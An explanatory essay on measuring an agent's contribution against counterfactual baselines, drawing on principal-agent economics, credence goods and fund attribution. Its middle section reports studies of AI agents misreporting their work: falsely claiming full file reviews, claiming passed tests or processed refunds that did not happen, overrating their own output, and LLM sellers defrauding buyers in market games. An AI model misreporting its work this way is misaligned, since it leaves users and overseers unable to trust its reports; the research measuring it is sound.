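# Judging an agent's performance when the agent chooses the benchmark

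## Outcomes, counterfactuals and benchmarks

A person or firm that delegates a task can usually see how it turned out. It is much harder to see how it would have turned out if someone else had done it, or if nobody had, and without that comparison the result is poor evidence of how well the job was done. Employers have this difficulty with staff, investors with fund managers, and patients with surgeons. It gets worse when whoever does the work also chooses the benchmark, because a report can then be accurate in every figure and still mislead its reader about what the work was worth.

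Economists call the party that delegates a task the *principal* and the party that carries it out the *agent*. The agent may be a human buyer or a piece of software. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies these terms to AI systems, including those in which one AI model hands subtasks to others. In that paper, as in the older economics, delegation goes wrong when the agent has information the principal lacks and also has different goals. Economists call the problem moral hazard when the agent hides what it did, such as whether a buyer really asked for five quotes. They call it adverse selection when the agent hides a fact about itself that predates the job, such as how good the buyer is.

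Households now face the same problem. OpenAI's assistant Dots browses the web, sends email and makes purchases through accounts the user connects. In December 2026, OpenAI extended it to subscribers paying $20 a month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Many people who would never have hired a purchasing agent can now have one, and most will keep no record of what they would have paid without it.

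### A printer for $820

Suppose a small firm asks a purchasing agent to buy an office printer. The agent pays $820 and reports "18% saved", which is correct against the list price of $1,000. Last year the firm paid $850 for the same model, and against that price the saving is 3.5%. A competent buyer shopping in the same week would have paid $790, and against that price the agent overpaid by 3.8%.

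All three percentages are true, but only the comparison with $790 bears on what the agent added. The *outcome* is what actually happened: one printer, $820 gone. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened had the agent not acted, or had another agent acted instead. The agent's *contribution* is the difference between them:

contribution = actual outcome − counterfactual outcome

If money spent counts as negative, the difference between the actual outcome and the benchmark is −820 − (−790) = −30. The firm is $30 worse off than it would have been with a competent buyer.

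Nobody observes the counterfactual. The firm bought one printer, and the $790 purchase never took place. People can only estimate the counterfactual, and such an estimate is a *baseline*. A *benchmark* is whatever standard of comparison a performance report states, such as a list price, last year's price or, for a mutual fund, a stock index. A benchmark can happen to be a good baseline, as last year's $850 would have been if printer prices had not changed. But the seller sets the list price, perhaps with discounts in mind, so a saving measured from it may be one that every customer gets.

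Baselines are also often less precise than benchmarks. Suppose the firm estimates from other sellers' quotes that week that a competent buyer would have paid between $775 and $805. An agent that paid $820 then lost the firm between $15 and $45. If the estimate had ranged from $770 to $840, the firm couldn't tell whether the agent had helped or hurt. A figure like "18% saved" has no such range, so it can easily look more reliable than a rough estimate against the right baseline, even when the price it is measured from is irrelevant.

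Chance also makes performance hard to judge. Rauba and colleagues give the example of a gold mine where a find is worth either $2,000 or $500. A miner who works hard makes the bigger find two times in three, and one who shirks makes it one time in three, so hard work adds $500 on average (an expected $1,500 against $1,000). But either miner can come back with either amount, so an owner who looks at a single dig learns little about how hard the miner worked. Over many digs the difference in averages becomes clear, which is why a baseline for a whole set of tasks is often more useful than one for a single task.

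Contribution also differs from what economists call agency loss, the gap between the outcome the principal wanted and the one it got. If the lowest price anywhere that week was $760, the agency loss on the printer is $60 and the contribution is −$30. An agent can fall well short of the ideal and still do much better than the alternatives.

In AI testing, a "benchmark" is usually a fixed set of tasks on which developers score their systems. *Test suite* is a less confusing name for this. OpenAI's LifeVal is an example. According to Forlini, it covers jobs such as finding and booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists, and OpenAI uses it to compare the cost of its own models on everyday tasks. A household can't tell from a high score at ordering groceries whether its own groceries cost more or less than they would have otherwise.

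### Four questions about a report of success

A report like "18% saved" combines the answers to four questions: whether the agent did the work, what resulted, what the result was compared with, and which cases the agent counted. The printer example shows how each answer can be wrong while the other three are right.

Suppose the firm had asked for quotes from five suppliers. The agent reports that it got five, but it actually took the first one it found. The $820 price is accurate, the printer works, the agent openly compares its price with $790, and there were no other purchases to omit. Only the account of the work is false. The harm comes later, when the firm relies on a procedure the agent didn't follow.

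In another case, the agent did get its five quotes, but its report leaves out $45 for delivery, which the seller billed on a separate invoice. The firm has therefore paid $865. If the $790 comparison price included delivery, the firm overpaid by $75, or 9.5%, even though the agent described its work honestly and chose a fair comparison.

The original report goes wrong only in its comparison, which leads readers to think the firm is $180 better off. The agent did the work, gave the correct price and reported the only purchase.

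The choice of cases can mislead even when the baseline is right. Suppose the agent bought ten printers over the year, paying $770 each for four and $820 each for the other six. A competent buyer would have paid $790 for each. The agent could truthfully report a 2.5% saving on the four cheaper printers, but the firm spent $8,000 on all ten, 1.3% more than the $7,900 a competent buyer would have spent.

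A log of the agent's actions mostly helps show whether the agent did the work. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes an audit of 63 public artifacts from the infrastructure around AI agents. Tool use and action traces were far easier to inspect than whether checks on the work were independent, or how the work could be undone or contested. The audit covers only what is publicly visible, so companies may have better controls that they don't disclose. A user who has only the log can confirm that the agent went to the shop and paid $820. She won't find the $790 in the log, since nobody paid it, and any rival quotes in it are ones that the agent chose to ask for.

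### No agent, or a different agent

The definition of a counterfactual allows two comparisons, which matter for different decisions. Suppose that without the agent, the firm's office manager would have spent an hour on the job and paid $835. The agent saved the firm $15 and an hour of the manager's time, less whatever the agent charges, but it paid $30 more than a competent buyer would have.

The $15 gain and the $30 loss are consistent because they are measured against different benchmarks. A firm deciding *whether to delegate* should look at what happens with no agent, and should keep delegating if the fee is small. A firm deciding *whom to hire* should look at what a different agent would have done, and should probably switch. A firm that confuses the two might take the job back in-house because of the $30 loss, and then pay $835 and lose the hour as well, or it might renew the contract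 because of the $15 gain and keep a mediocre buyer.

Both comparisons need more detail to be meaningful. "A different agent" might be the average one on the market, the best one, or the one the firm could have hired for that fee. "No agent" might mean that the manager buys the printer, or that the firm keeps using the old one for two more years. In the second case, $835 isn't the relevant price, and whether to buy a printer at all comes into question. People also can't make the comparison just from having used an agent. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an office market run by AI agents, people with weaker agents got worse deals and didn't notice.

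### Credence goods

Buyers cannot judge the quality of some services even after receiving them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, named these services *credence goods*, extending an older classification of what buyers know and when. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, illustrate that classification with everyday items. Buyers know what petrol is like without looking at it, they inspect clothes before paying, and they find out what a wine is like by drinking it. After a car repair, the owner can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, explain that the customer can judge afterwards whether the service was sufficient, but not whether it was necessary.

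So the driver knows the outcome but not the counterfactual, which is what a cheaper repair would have done. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, sort the resulting abuses into three types. Undertreatment is a cheap fix for a problem that needed an expensive one. Overtreatment is the reverse, as when a taxi driver takes a stranger the long way round. Overcharging is doing the cheap job and billing for the expensive one.

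Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite two findings on how common unnecessary treatments and repairs are. In a Swiss study, the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors and their families provide a rough estimate of what patients would choose if they knew what the surgeon knows. It is rough because doctors may be healthier than other people or more wary of surgery. A survey by the US Department of Transportation estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. If that is anywhere near right, comparing one garage with another would miss much of the waste, because the other garage might well have replaced the part too. The driver would need to know what happens with a smaller repair, or none.

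In practice, a purchasing agent's service behaves like a credence good whenever checking it takes more time than the likely savings are worth. It isn't a pure credence good, because the firm could look up printer prices itself. But that would take up the hour the firm hoped to save by delegating, and hardly anyone will spend an hour to recover a possible $30.

The natural hope is that repeat business keeps such sellers honest, since a cheat loses customers. But customers leave over failures they *notice*. A model by Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, makes the dependence easy to see. An AI agent resells answers and can privately spend effort on checking them. It keeps up a given level of checking only if

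cost of checking ≤ weight on the future × (error rate without checking − error rate with checking) × value of keeping the customer

The model assumes that a user sees every bad answer and leaves at once, so the term in brackets is also the reduction in the agent's risk of losing the customer. If users notice only one error in ten, the reduction shrinks to a tenth. If they notice none, it is zero, and the agent has no selfish reason to check anything. A driver who paid for an engine he didn't need is close to that extreme, because the car runs well and he may recommend the garage to his friends. A firm that has just read "18% saved" may likewise recommend the agent.

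Dulleck and colleagues tested the effect of reputation in a laboratory market with 936 students. Buyers had a big or a small problem with equal probability and didn't know which. Sellers knew, chose a treatment costing them 6 points or 2, and picked which of their two posted prices to charge. Each game ran for 16 rounds. In the version with no safeguards, letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before raised the share of possible trades that went ahead from 45% to 63% and cut overcharging from 88% to 62% of the cases where it could occur. But undertreatment barely changed (53% without reputation, 56% with it), and the market's efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that people realised, did not improve significantly from 18%. Dulleck and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments on goods whose quality buyers do discover after purchase, where reputation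 made the market more efficient.

The experiment doesn't isolate invisibility as the cause, since buyers could infer undertreatment from their payoffs and reputation still failed to reduce it. Other features of the design worked against reputation. Buyers learned nothing about how a seller had treated anyone else, everyone knew when the game would end, and in this version an unhappy buyer could refuse to trade but could not pick another seller. Public reviews might do better. Darby and Karni discussed a "client relationship" in which the fear of losing a loyal customer, and of what that customer would tell others, restrains the seller. Later theory is mixed. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite some models in which reputation improves these markets and others in which it harms them. Overall, reputation probably disciplines credence sellers poorly, but it would be too strong to say that it doesn't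 discipline them at all.

Similar weaknesses appear when AI models play both sides. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, ran much the same 16-round market with copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as buyers and sellers. Sellers with default or self-interested instructions cheated round after round. Buyers kept coming back because they focused on low prices and largely ignored which treatment earned the seller more. Adding reputation had small effects, often reducing undertreatment and overcharging but increasing overtreatment. Instructing sellers to care about the total gain to both sides, by contrast, nearly eliminated the fraud. These results come from one model, since superseded, in a stylised game, so the exact rates shouldn't be given much weight.

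The student experiment's most relevant result for agents' reports concerns proof of work. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open their survey with the old advice to have the mechanic put the replaced part in the trunk of the car. In theory, such verification can be enough to make the market efficient, because sellers would then post prices that earn them the same profit on either treatment and would have no reason to lie. In the experiment, sellers posted such prices only about 4% of the time, and efficiency with verification was 16%, no better than without it. Making sellers liable for fixing the problem raised efficiency to 84%, although they still overcharged in three-quarters of the cases where they could.

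An AI agent's action log is like the old part a mechanic leaves in the customer's trunk. It shows her that something was replaced, but unless she knows about cars, she can't tell whether it needed replacing. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that in many repair trades the chamber of commerce provides a comparison by publishing standard working times for common repairs, so a customer can check the hours on the bill against a number the mechanic didn't choose.

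## What AI agents report about their own work

Whether an agent did the work it describes should be the easiest of the four questions to settle, because anyone with the transcript of the agent's actions can check the report against it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 1,140 file reviews by twelve AI models. The agent left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of the reviews, and 80.4% of those reviews misled the reader about it.

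### File reviews with unread files

The OverclaimBench test counts an agent as *overclaiming* when its final response reports work, or a level of completion, that its own record contradicts. This definition doesn't require guessing what the agent intended. An agent that skips half the files is overclaiming if it claims to have read them all, but not if it admits skipping them, regardless of the quality of its review.

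In each of the five scenarios, the agent receives a folder and has to write a one-page brief. Three scenarios involve code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of an infrastructure configuration (100 files) and a decision on whether payments software is ready for release (221 files). In another, the agent checks 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off, and in the last, it turns a software team's backlog of 519 documents into a work plan. Smyth and colleagues planted fifteen defects across the five folders, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off, and recorded which lines a reader has to see to spot each one.

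Every folder fits within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every proprietary model, so length doesn't explain the files those models left unread. The prompts put no pressure on the agent to lie and included a direct request to report how it had scoped its review, so an agent that didn't mention a gap left it out of its answer to that request.

The rule for what counts as reading is lenient. A file is "touched" if the output of any tool the agent used includes a line found nowhere else in the folder, so a keyword search that returns one such line from a long file earns credit for the whole file. Smyth and colleagues chose this rule because selective searching can be a legitimate way to review code. The agent touched every file in 32.1% of reviews, but only 19.3% would have passed a stricter rule requiring it to read every unique line.

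For the incomplete reviews, a separate AI model (Claude Opus 4.8) compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files and judged whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it out, or falsely claimed a full review. Smyth and colleagues call the last two kinds of report misleading. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code scenarios.

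| Model | Reviews | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Left the gap out | Falsely claimed a full review | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
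| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 100 | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100 | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |

The models also misled in different ways. Claude Opus 5 always either disclosed gaps in its reading or falsely claimed to have read everything. Grok-4.6 made only 8 false claims but failed to mention a gap 54 times. A test that counted only false claims would rank Grok as the most honest of the twelve models, although three-quarters of its incomplete reviews were misleading.

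In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 files but reported that it had read them all in full. In a release check, GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show the agent what is in it. Agents can disclose such gaps. Claude Opus 5 read 74 of the proofs line by line and named 113 unread ones as "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

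When agents falsely claimed that a review was complete, they missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% when they touched every file. The unread lines explain the misses, rather than the false claim itself. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the lines that reveal it, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. When agents admitted a gap, they missed even more defects (76.8%), partly because many of those were proof reviews, where the defects were harder to spot. An honest report therefore doesn't show that the work was thorough, but it does give the reader a reason to check it again.

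Models sometimes missed an error even after reading the lines that contained it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. When the model certified the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form without noting the change. They tentatively suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given. A transcript of that run would show only that the model had opened the file, not whether it had checked the proof.

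Smyth and colleagues ran a second experiment, with six models and 1,200 runs, to test whether dividing up the reading helps. They either required or forbade the main agent to use subagents, which are other AI agents that it directs. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading also rose, from 80.7% to 93.8%. Users were still better off, because incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, and misleading ones fell from 276 to 183.

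The reason agents overclaim is less certain. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards agents for appearing to finish, since claiming to have finished a long job takes much less work than finishing it. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out later, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading. The training may still have helped, because nobody knows how GPT-5.6 would have behaved without it.

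These rates don't show how often agents would misreport other tasks, because they come from only five scenarios, however often each was repeated. Smyth and colleagues built the folders to require thorough reading, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably elicit the behaviour. They also refined the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. The AI judge is a smaller concern because it gave the same verdict all eight times on 91.1% of the incomplete reviews, although it could still be consistently wrong. The 67.9% figure doesn't depend on the judge, since it comes directly from the transcripts.

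### Misreporting in everyday use

Agents also misreport their work in developers' own projects. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 logged sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which the agent went wrong and the developer objected. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by claiming that a feature worked or a test had passed when the developer's next message showed otherwise.

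The 22.6% figure is a share of breakdowns, not of sessions, and it leaves out false reports that the developer believed or quietly fixed. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the share of breakdowns involving misreporting grew, but breakdowns themselves became rarer, so false reports may still have declined. The growth in that share is also not statistically clear when code editors and command-line programs are considered separately.

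*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) sorts 6,623 failures that users described on Reddit into 23 kinds. In 10.3% of them, the agent misreported what it had done. One agent told its user that it had updated 15 files, but the user later discovered that one of them hadn't really changed. These posts can't show how often agents misreport their work either, because how often a kind of failure came up on Reddit had almost no correlation with how many of the 73 experienced users in a follow-up study had encountered it.

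In the follow-up study, participants read short scenarios and rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to rate the more serious kinds of failure as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61), and they rated misreported actions as both serious and hard to notice. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who merely found it plausible. One would expect this even if most false reports go undetected, because people who still believe a false report don't know they have experienced a failure.

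### When success is the only report

False reports also reduce the value of an agent's true ones. Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that an agent will finish a job, and the agent then reports success. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the report on the odds:

odds after the report = odds before × P(reports success if the job is done) / P(reports success if it isn't)

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of doing a job, which is odds of 4 to 1, and always reports success when it has done it. If it also reports success after one failure in ten, a report of success multiplies the odds by 10, to 40 to 1, and the user can be about 98% confident that the job is done. If it reports success after half its failures, the odds are 8 to 1, or 89%. If it reports success after every failure, the odds stay at 4 to 1, so the report carries no information even though it is true four times out of five.

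Some agents behave this way. In AppWorld, a test suite of tasks in simulated personal apps, agents can write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) found that two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time, and so excluded them from the analysis. The other two sometimes wrote "fail", but they wrote "success" in 75.8% of the failed runs where they gave a status. At that rate, a report of success would raise the user's 80% only to 84%.

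Newer models reported their work more accurately in simulated customer service, but still not reliably. Advani examined 1,730 failed conversations by eight models. The agents claimed success in 45% of the airline failures and 48% of the retail failures, with messages such as "your refund has been processed" when no refund existed. The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to argue in its written reasoning that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

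On telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the agent claimed success in only 3% of its failures. Agents may misreport less when someone else can check. Advani warns that the low rate could also reflect some other feature of telecom tasks, since telecom was the only such domain and produced just 15 false claims.

The same calculation shows that the reports in OverclaimBench told readers little about whether a review had touched every file. Overall, 32% of reviews had, compared with 37% of those whose reports admitted no gap (366 of 988). The chance rose from 22% to 23% for GPT-5.6-luna and from 39% to 52% for Claude Opus 5, which is more useful but hardly enough to justify signing off a release. An explicit claim of completeness raised the overall chance to at most 47%, because 409 incomplete reviews made the claim and at most 366 complete ones did.

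Agents can also succeed without reporting it. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, had AI models carry out tasks in simulated houses, such as finding an object or turning on a lamp, and scored the result separately from the final report. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B each reached the goal in about 40% of episodes. Doubao both reached it and reported correctly in 37.1% of episodes, but InternVL did so in only 17.4%, often because it ran out of steps without reporting anything. Doing a task and recognising that it is done seem to be partly separate abilities, so agents that get better at their work won't necessarily get better at reporting it.

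### Models as graders

Advani tested whether other AI models could detect false successes, giving five models the customer-service transcripts under several sets of instructions. Each judge's score was the chance that it would find a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The best judge scored 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. They tended to take a confident closing message as evidence that the task was complete, and false successes end with such messages.

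A simple classifier trained on word patterns scored about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. When human reviewers could check only a tenth of the cases, the cases it selected included 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best AI judge. But half of its alarms were false, and its score fell below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. It recognises how current agents write when they are wrong, and developers could easily change that writing without making the agents more truthful. Checking whether the refund exists is more reliable wherever the user can do it.

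Many tasks have no such fact to look up, so someone has to judge how good the work is. The research organisation Epoch AI tests models on jobs that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. It holds the models to the same standards as people, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for an employee. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

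Overrating its own work is a serious flaw in an agent that estimates its own contribution. Suppose a fair reader would give a colleague's draft 7 out of 10 and the agent's draft 6. Replacing the colleague's draft with the agent's lowers the quality by one point. If the agent also gives the colleague's draft a 7 but gives its own an 8, it will report an improvement of one point, and the transcript will show that it did compare the two drafts.

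The right remedy for inflated self-grades depends on their cause. If a model favours writing that resembles its own, a grader from a different developer may correct the bias. If models can't recognise better work, changing the grader won't help much and a person has to judge the work. Users rarely complain about inflated self-grades, which made up only 33 of the 6,623 failures that Mittal and colleagues collected. Such grades may be rare, or users who see only the agent's grade may have nothing to compare it with.

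In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) took precautions against this bias when they tested AI assistants on simulated errands. They used graders from two model families, only for questions that fixed checks of the bookings and mailboxes couldn't settle, and read every violation the graders flagged. These precautions are sensible, but Olieslagers and colleagues work for Wajo, whose own assistant came out ahead, and they also designed the errands. Unbiased graders can't correct for tasks that happen to suit one assistant.

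### Time saved, by the model's own estimate

Some AI companies now let their models estimate the counterfactual as well. For Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Claude estimated how long the tasks in 100,000 of its own conversations would take with and without AI. On average, it estimated that a task would take about 90 minutes without AI and that AI reduced the time by about 80%. Anthropic extrapolated that AI could raise US labour productivity growth by 1.8% a year over the next decade, roughly double the recent rate, but cautioned that this wasn't a forecast.

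METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) applies Anthropic's ratio, the estimated time without AI divided by the estimated time with it, to each person's daily work with coding agents. The ratio is 5 for the 90-minute task. It is easy to compute from transcripts, but they contain no information about how long the work would have taken without AI, though they record a great deal about the time with it.

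Anthropic tested Claude's estimates of how long software jobs take, using project-tracking tickets that also recorded the actual times. The rank correlation between Claude's estimates and the actual times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. Claude was therefore almost as good as the developers at telling long jobs from short ones, though neither was very accurate. Claude also tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones, which would make time savings look too large on short tasks and too small on long ones.

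A rank correlation measures only how well the estimates are ordered. If Claude doubled every estimate, the correlation would still be 0.44. But if the task estimated at 90 minutes really takes a person 45 minutes, the saving is 27 minutes, not 72. The tickets also covered only software work, while people bring Claude many other kinds of tasks, and skill at estimating how long a bug fix takes may not carry over to estimating the time for a lesson plan.

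The time *with* AI is uncertain too. Anthropic acknowledges that the study can't measure time people spend on a task outside the conversation. Someone who spends another 40 minutes checking and correcting Claude's answer has saved 32 minutes, not 72. Someone who would never have done the task without Claude has saved no time and has spent 18 minutes, though the result may well have been worth it. Better estimates of task length from Claude wouldn't distinguish these cases. That requires withholding AI from some tasks and comparing them with the rest, as METR did in a randomised trial with developers.

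An *independent baseline* is one that the agent does not choose or compute and cannot influence. Claude computes this one, for a company that benefits from a large answer. That interest could bias the answer upward, while Claude's tendency to underestimate long tasks biases it downward. An outsider can't tell from the estimates alone whether the answer is too high or too low, or by how much.

Anthropic relied on its models' judgement again in September 2026, when it used their ratings to estimate how much of its own AI research and development Claude had led. The estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. If the same model applied the same standard in both months, a steady bias would distort each month's figure more than the growth between them. A rating of who led a project is harder to check than an estimate of its length, because no ticket records who led it. Even a perfect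 rating would not show how much more slowly the research would have gone without Claude. Anthropic's staff might have led the same projects and finished a week later, or never started them.

Suppose an agent opens all 221 files in the release check, finds the four planted defects, and reports that it did in 20 minutes what would take an engineer two days. The transcript can confirm the files, the defects and the 20 minutes. If the agent had skipped 85 files, the transcript would show that too, and a company could prevent false coverage claims by having software fill in the figure from the transcript. But the two days, like the competent buyer's $790, appear nowhere in the transcript, so checking it can't show whether the agent chose a flattering benchmark. If an engineer with the usual scanning tools would have found the same four defects in an hour, the agent saved only 40 minutes, even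 though everything it said about its own actions is true.

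## Separating an agent's contribution from its circumstances

A mutual fund's published return is usually accurate, but it doesn't show how much the manager contributed to the result. In a good year for shares, most share funds make money, including those whose managers have no talent for picking shares. Fund analysts have worked on this problem since the 1960s. Their remedy is *attribution*, dividing a result into the parts due to the manager's skill, the manager's circumstances and chance. The same methods can help in judging an AI agent whose log is honest and whose results look good.

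### Jensen's alpha

Investors dislike risk, so risky investments have to pay more on average than safe ones. A manager can therefore raise a fund's expected return just by taking more risk. Jensen (1968), in *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945-1964*, allowed for this by comparing each fund with what an unskilled investor would have earned at the same level of risk:

alpha = fund return − [risk-free rate + beta × (market return − risk-free rate)]

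The risk-free rate is what a safe government bond pays. Beta measures how strongly the fund moves with the market, so when the market does 1 point better, a fund with a beta of 1.5 tends to do 1.5 points better. (Formally, beta is the covariance of the fund's return with the market's, divided by the variance of the market's return.) The part in square brackets is a baseline, and alpha estimates the manager's contribution.

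Suppose a fund returns 12% in a year when the market returns 9% and the risk-free rate is 3%. The manager can truthfully report beating the market by 3 points, but if the fund's beta is 1.5, the baseline is 3 + 1.5 × 6 = 12%, and alpha is zero. An investor could have earned the same 12% without the manager by borrowing $50 at 3% for every $100 of her own and putting the $150 into an index fund. She would have made $13.50 on the fund and paid $1.50 in interest. If the market had fallen 9%, the baseline would have been a loss of 15%.

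Jensen estimated alpha and beta together by fitting a straight line to each fund's yearly returns plotted against the market's, both measured above the risk-free rate. Beta is the slope of the line and alpha is its intercept. Earlier studies had mostly ranked funds against each other, which puts some fund first even when all of them are bad. Alpha compares each fund with a fixed standard, because zero is the alpha someone could expect from buying shares at random and holding them.

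After expenses, 76 of the 115 funds that Jensen studied had negative alphas, and the average alpha was −1.1% a year. Adding back management expenses raised the average only to −0.4%. The sample left out funds that had closed, so the true average was probably lower. Three funds had positive alphas that were statistically significant at the 5% level, but luck alone would produce about six among 115 managers with no skill.

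The best alpha, +5.8% a year, belonged to a utilities fund, and the worst, −8.1%, to an aerospace and science fund. Jensen measured both against Standard & Poor's index of the whole market, so each alpha may reflect the manager's skill or lack of it, but it also includes any industry returns that the fund's beta didn't predict. The utilities fund's manager might have looked quite ordinary if the fund had been compared with other utilities.

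### Easy tickets and hard tickets

An AI agent that answers customer-support tickets can get an easier or harder mix of work than whoever it is compared with. Fund analysts have a method for this kind of problem. In 1972, a working group of British investment analysts proposed comparing each fund with an imaginary one (Bacon, 2019, *Performance Attribution*). The imaginary fund divides its money between sectors as the manager did, but earns the index return in each sector. If it beats the benchmark, the manager chose good sectors. If the real fund beats the imaginary one, the manager chose good shares within those sectors.

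The version that most analysts now use for shares comes from Brinson and Fachler's work in 1985. CFA Institute's *Guide for Best Practices in Return Attribution Reporting* (2025), a draft from the investment industry's main professional body, gives a worked example. Rewritten for support tickets, the calculation for each type of ticket is:

allocation = (agent's share of this type − comparison group's share) × (comparison group's rate on this type − its overall rate)

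selection = comparison group's share × (agent's rate − comparison group's rate)

interaction = (agent's share − comparison group's share) × (agent's rate − comparison group's rate)

Here a "share" is the fraction of tickets that are of this type, and a "rate" is the percentage resolved. Adding up all three effects over all types gives the agent's total lead. Suppose a firm compares its AI agent with its human staff, and the agent resolves 69.4% of its tickets against the staff's 60%:

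| Tickets | Staff's share | Agent's share | Staff resolve | Agent resolves | Allocation | Selection | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 80% | 80% | 78% | +6.0 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Hard | 50% | 20% | 40% | 35% | +6.0 | −2.5 | +1.5 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 60% | 69.4% | +12.0 | −3.5 | +0.9 |

The agent did worse than the staff on both easy and hard tickets, but it led by 9.4 points overall because it had so few hard ones. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

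The interaction term is the difference between two reasonable measures of skill. On the agent's mix of tickets, the staff would have resolved 72%, so the agent fell 2.6 points short. On the staff's mix, the agent would have resolved 56.5%, 3.5 points below the staff's 60%. The gap is smaller on the agent's mix because the agent is weakest on hard tickets and got few of them. A firm should use the 2.6-point gap to judge what the agent contributed last month, and the 3.5-point gap if it plans to give the agent the staff's workload. CFA Institute recommends either showing interaction separately or adding it to selection, which gives −2.6 here. It warns against ignoring interaction or splitting it evenly between the other two effects.

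Fund analysts usually count allocation as part of the manager's skill, because the manager chose the sectors. That reasoning doesn't carry over to support work, even if the agent chose its own tickets. A manager who avoids a falling sector saves investors money, but when an agent avoids a hard ticket, somebody else has to handle it. Suppose 1,000 tickets arrive, half of them hard. The agent takes 400 easy ones and 100 hard ones, and resolves 347, or 69.4%. The staff take the rest, of which 400 are hard, and at their usual rates they resolve 240, or 48%. The agent looks 21.4 points better than its colleagues. But together they resolved 587 tickets, fewer than the 600 the staff would have resolved by themselves, given the time.

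The split can also mislead when tickets in the same category vary in difficulty. If the agent gets the easiest of the easy tickets, its 78% overstates its skill, and if its few hard tickets are unusually difficult, the staff might have done no better than 35% on them. Who assigns the labels also matters, because an agent that rates a ticket's difficulty after working on it could label its failures "hard", which would improve its apparent skill on easy tickets.

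CFA Institute advises firms not to present attribution if they have no appropriate benchmark. (Its *Work in Process* page lists the final guide as released in October 2026.) The advice is sensible, but it assumes that analysts can recognise an appropriate benchmark.

### Roll's critique

Roll (1978), in *Ambiguity when Performance is Measured by the Securities Market Line*, imagined a contest between money managers. Each contestant picks a portfolio from the same list of assets, the judges observe the returns over several periods, and anyone who keeps winning counts as a superior manager. The securities market line shows the expected return for each level of beta, and every portfolio with an alpha of zero lies on it. The judges have to choose an index to draw this line.

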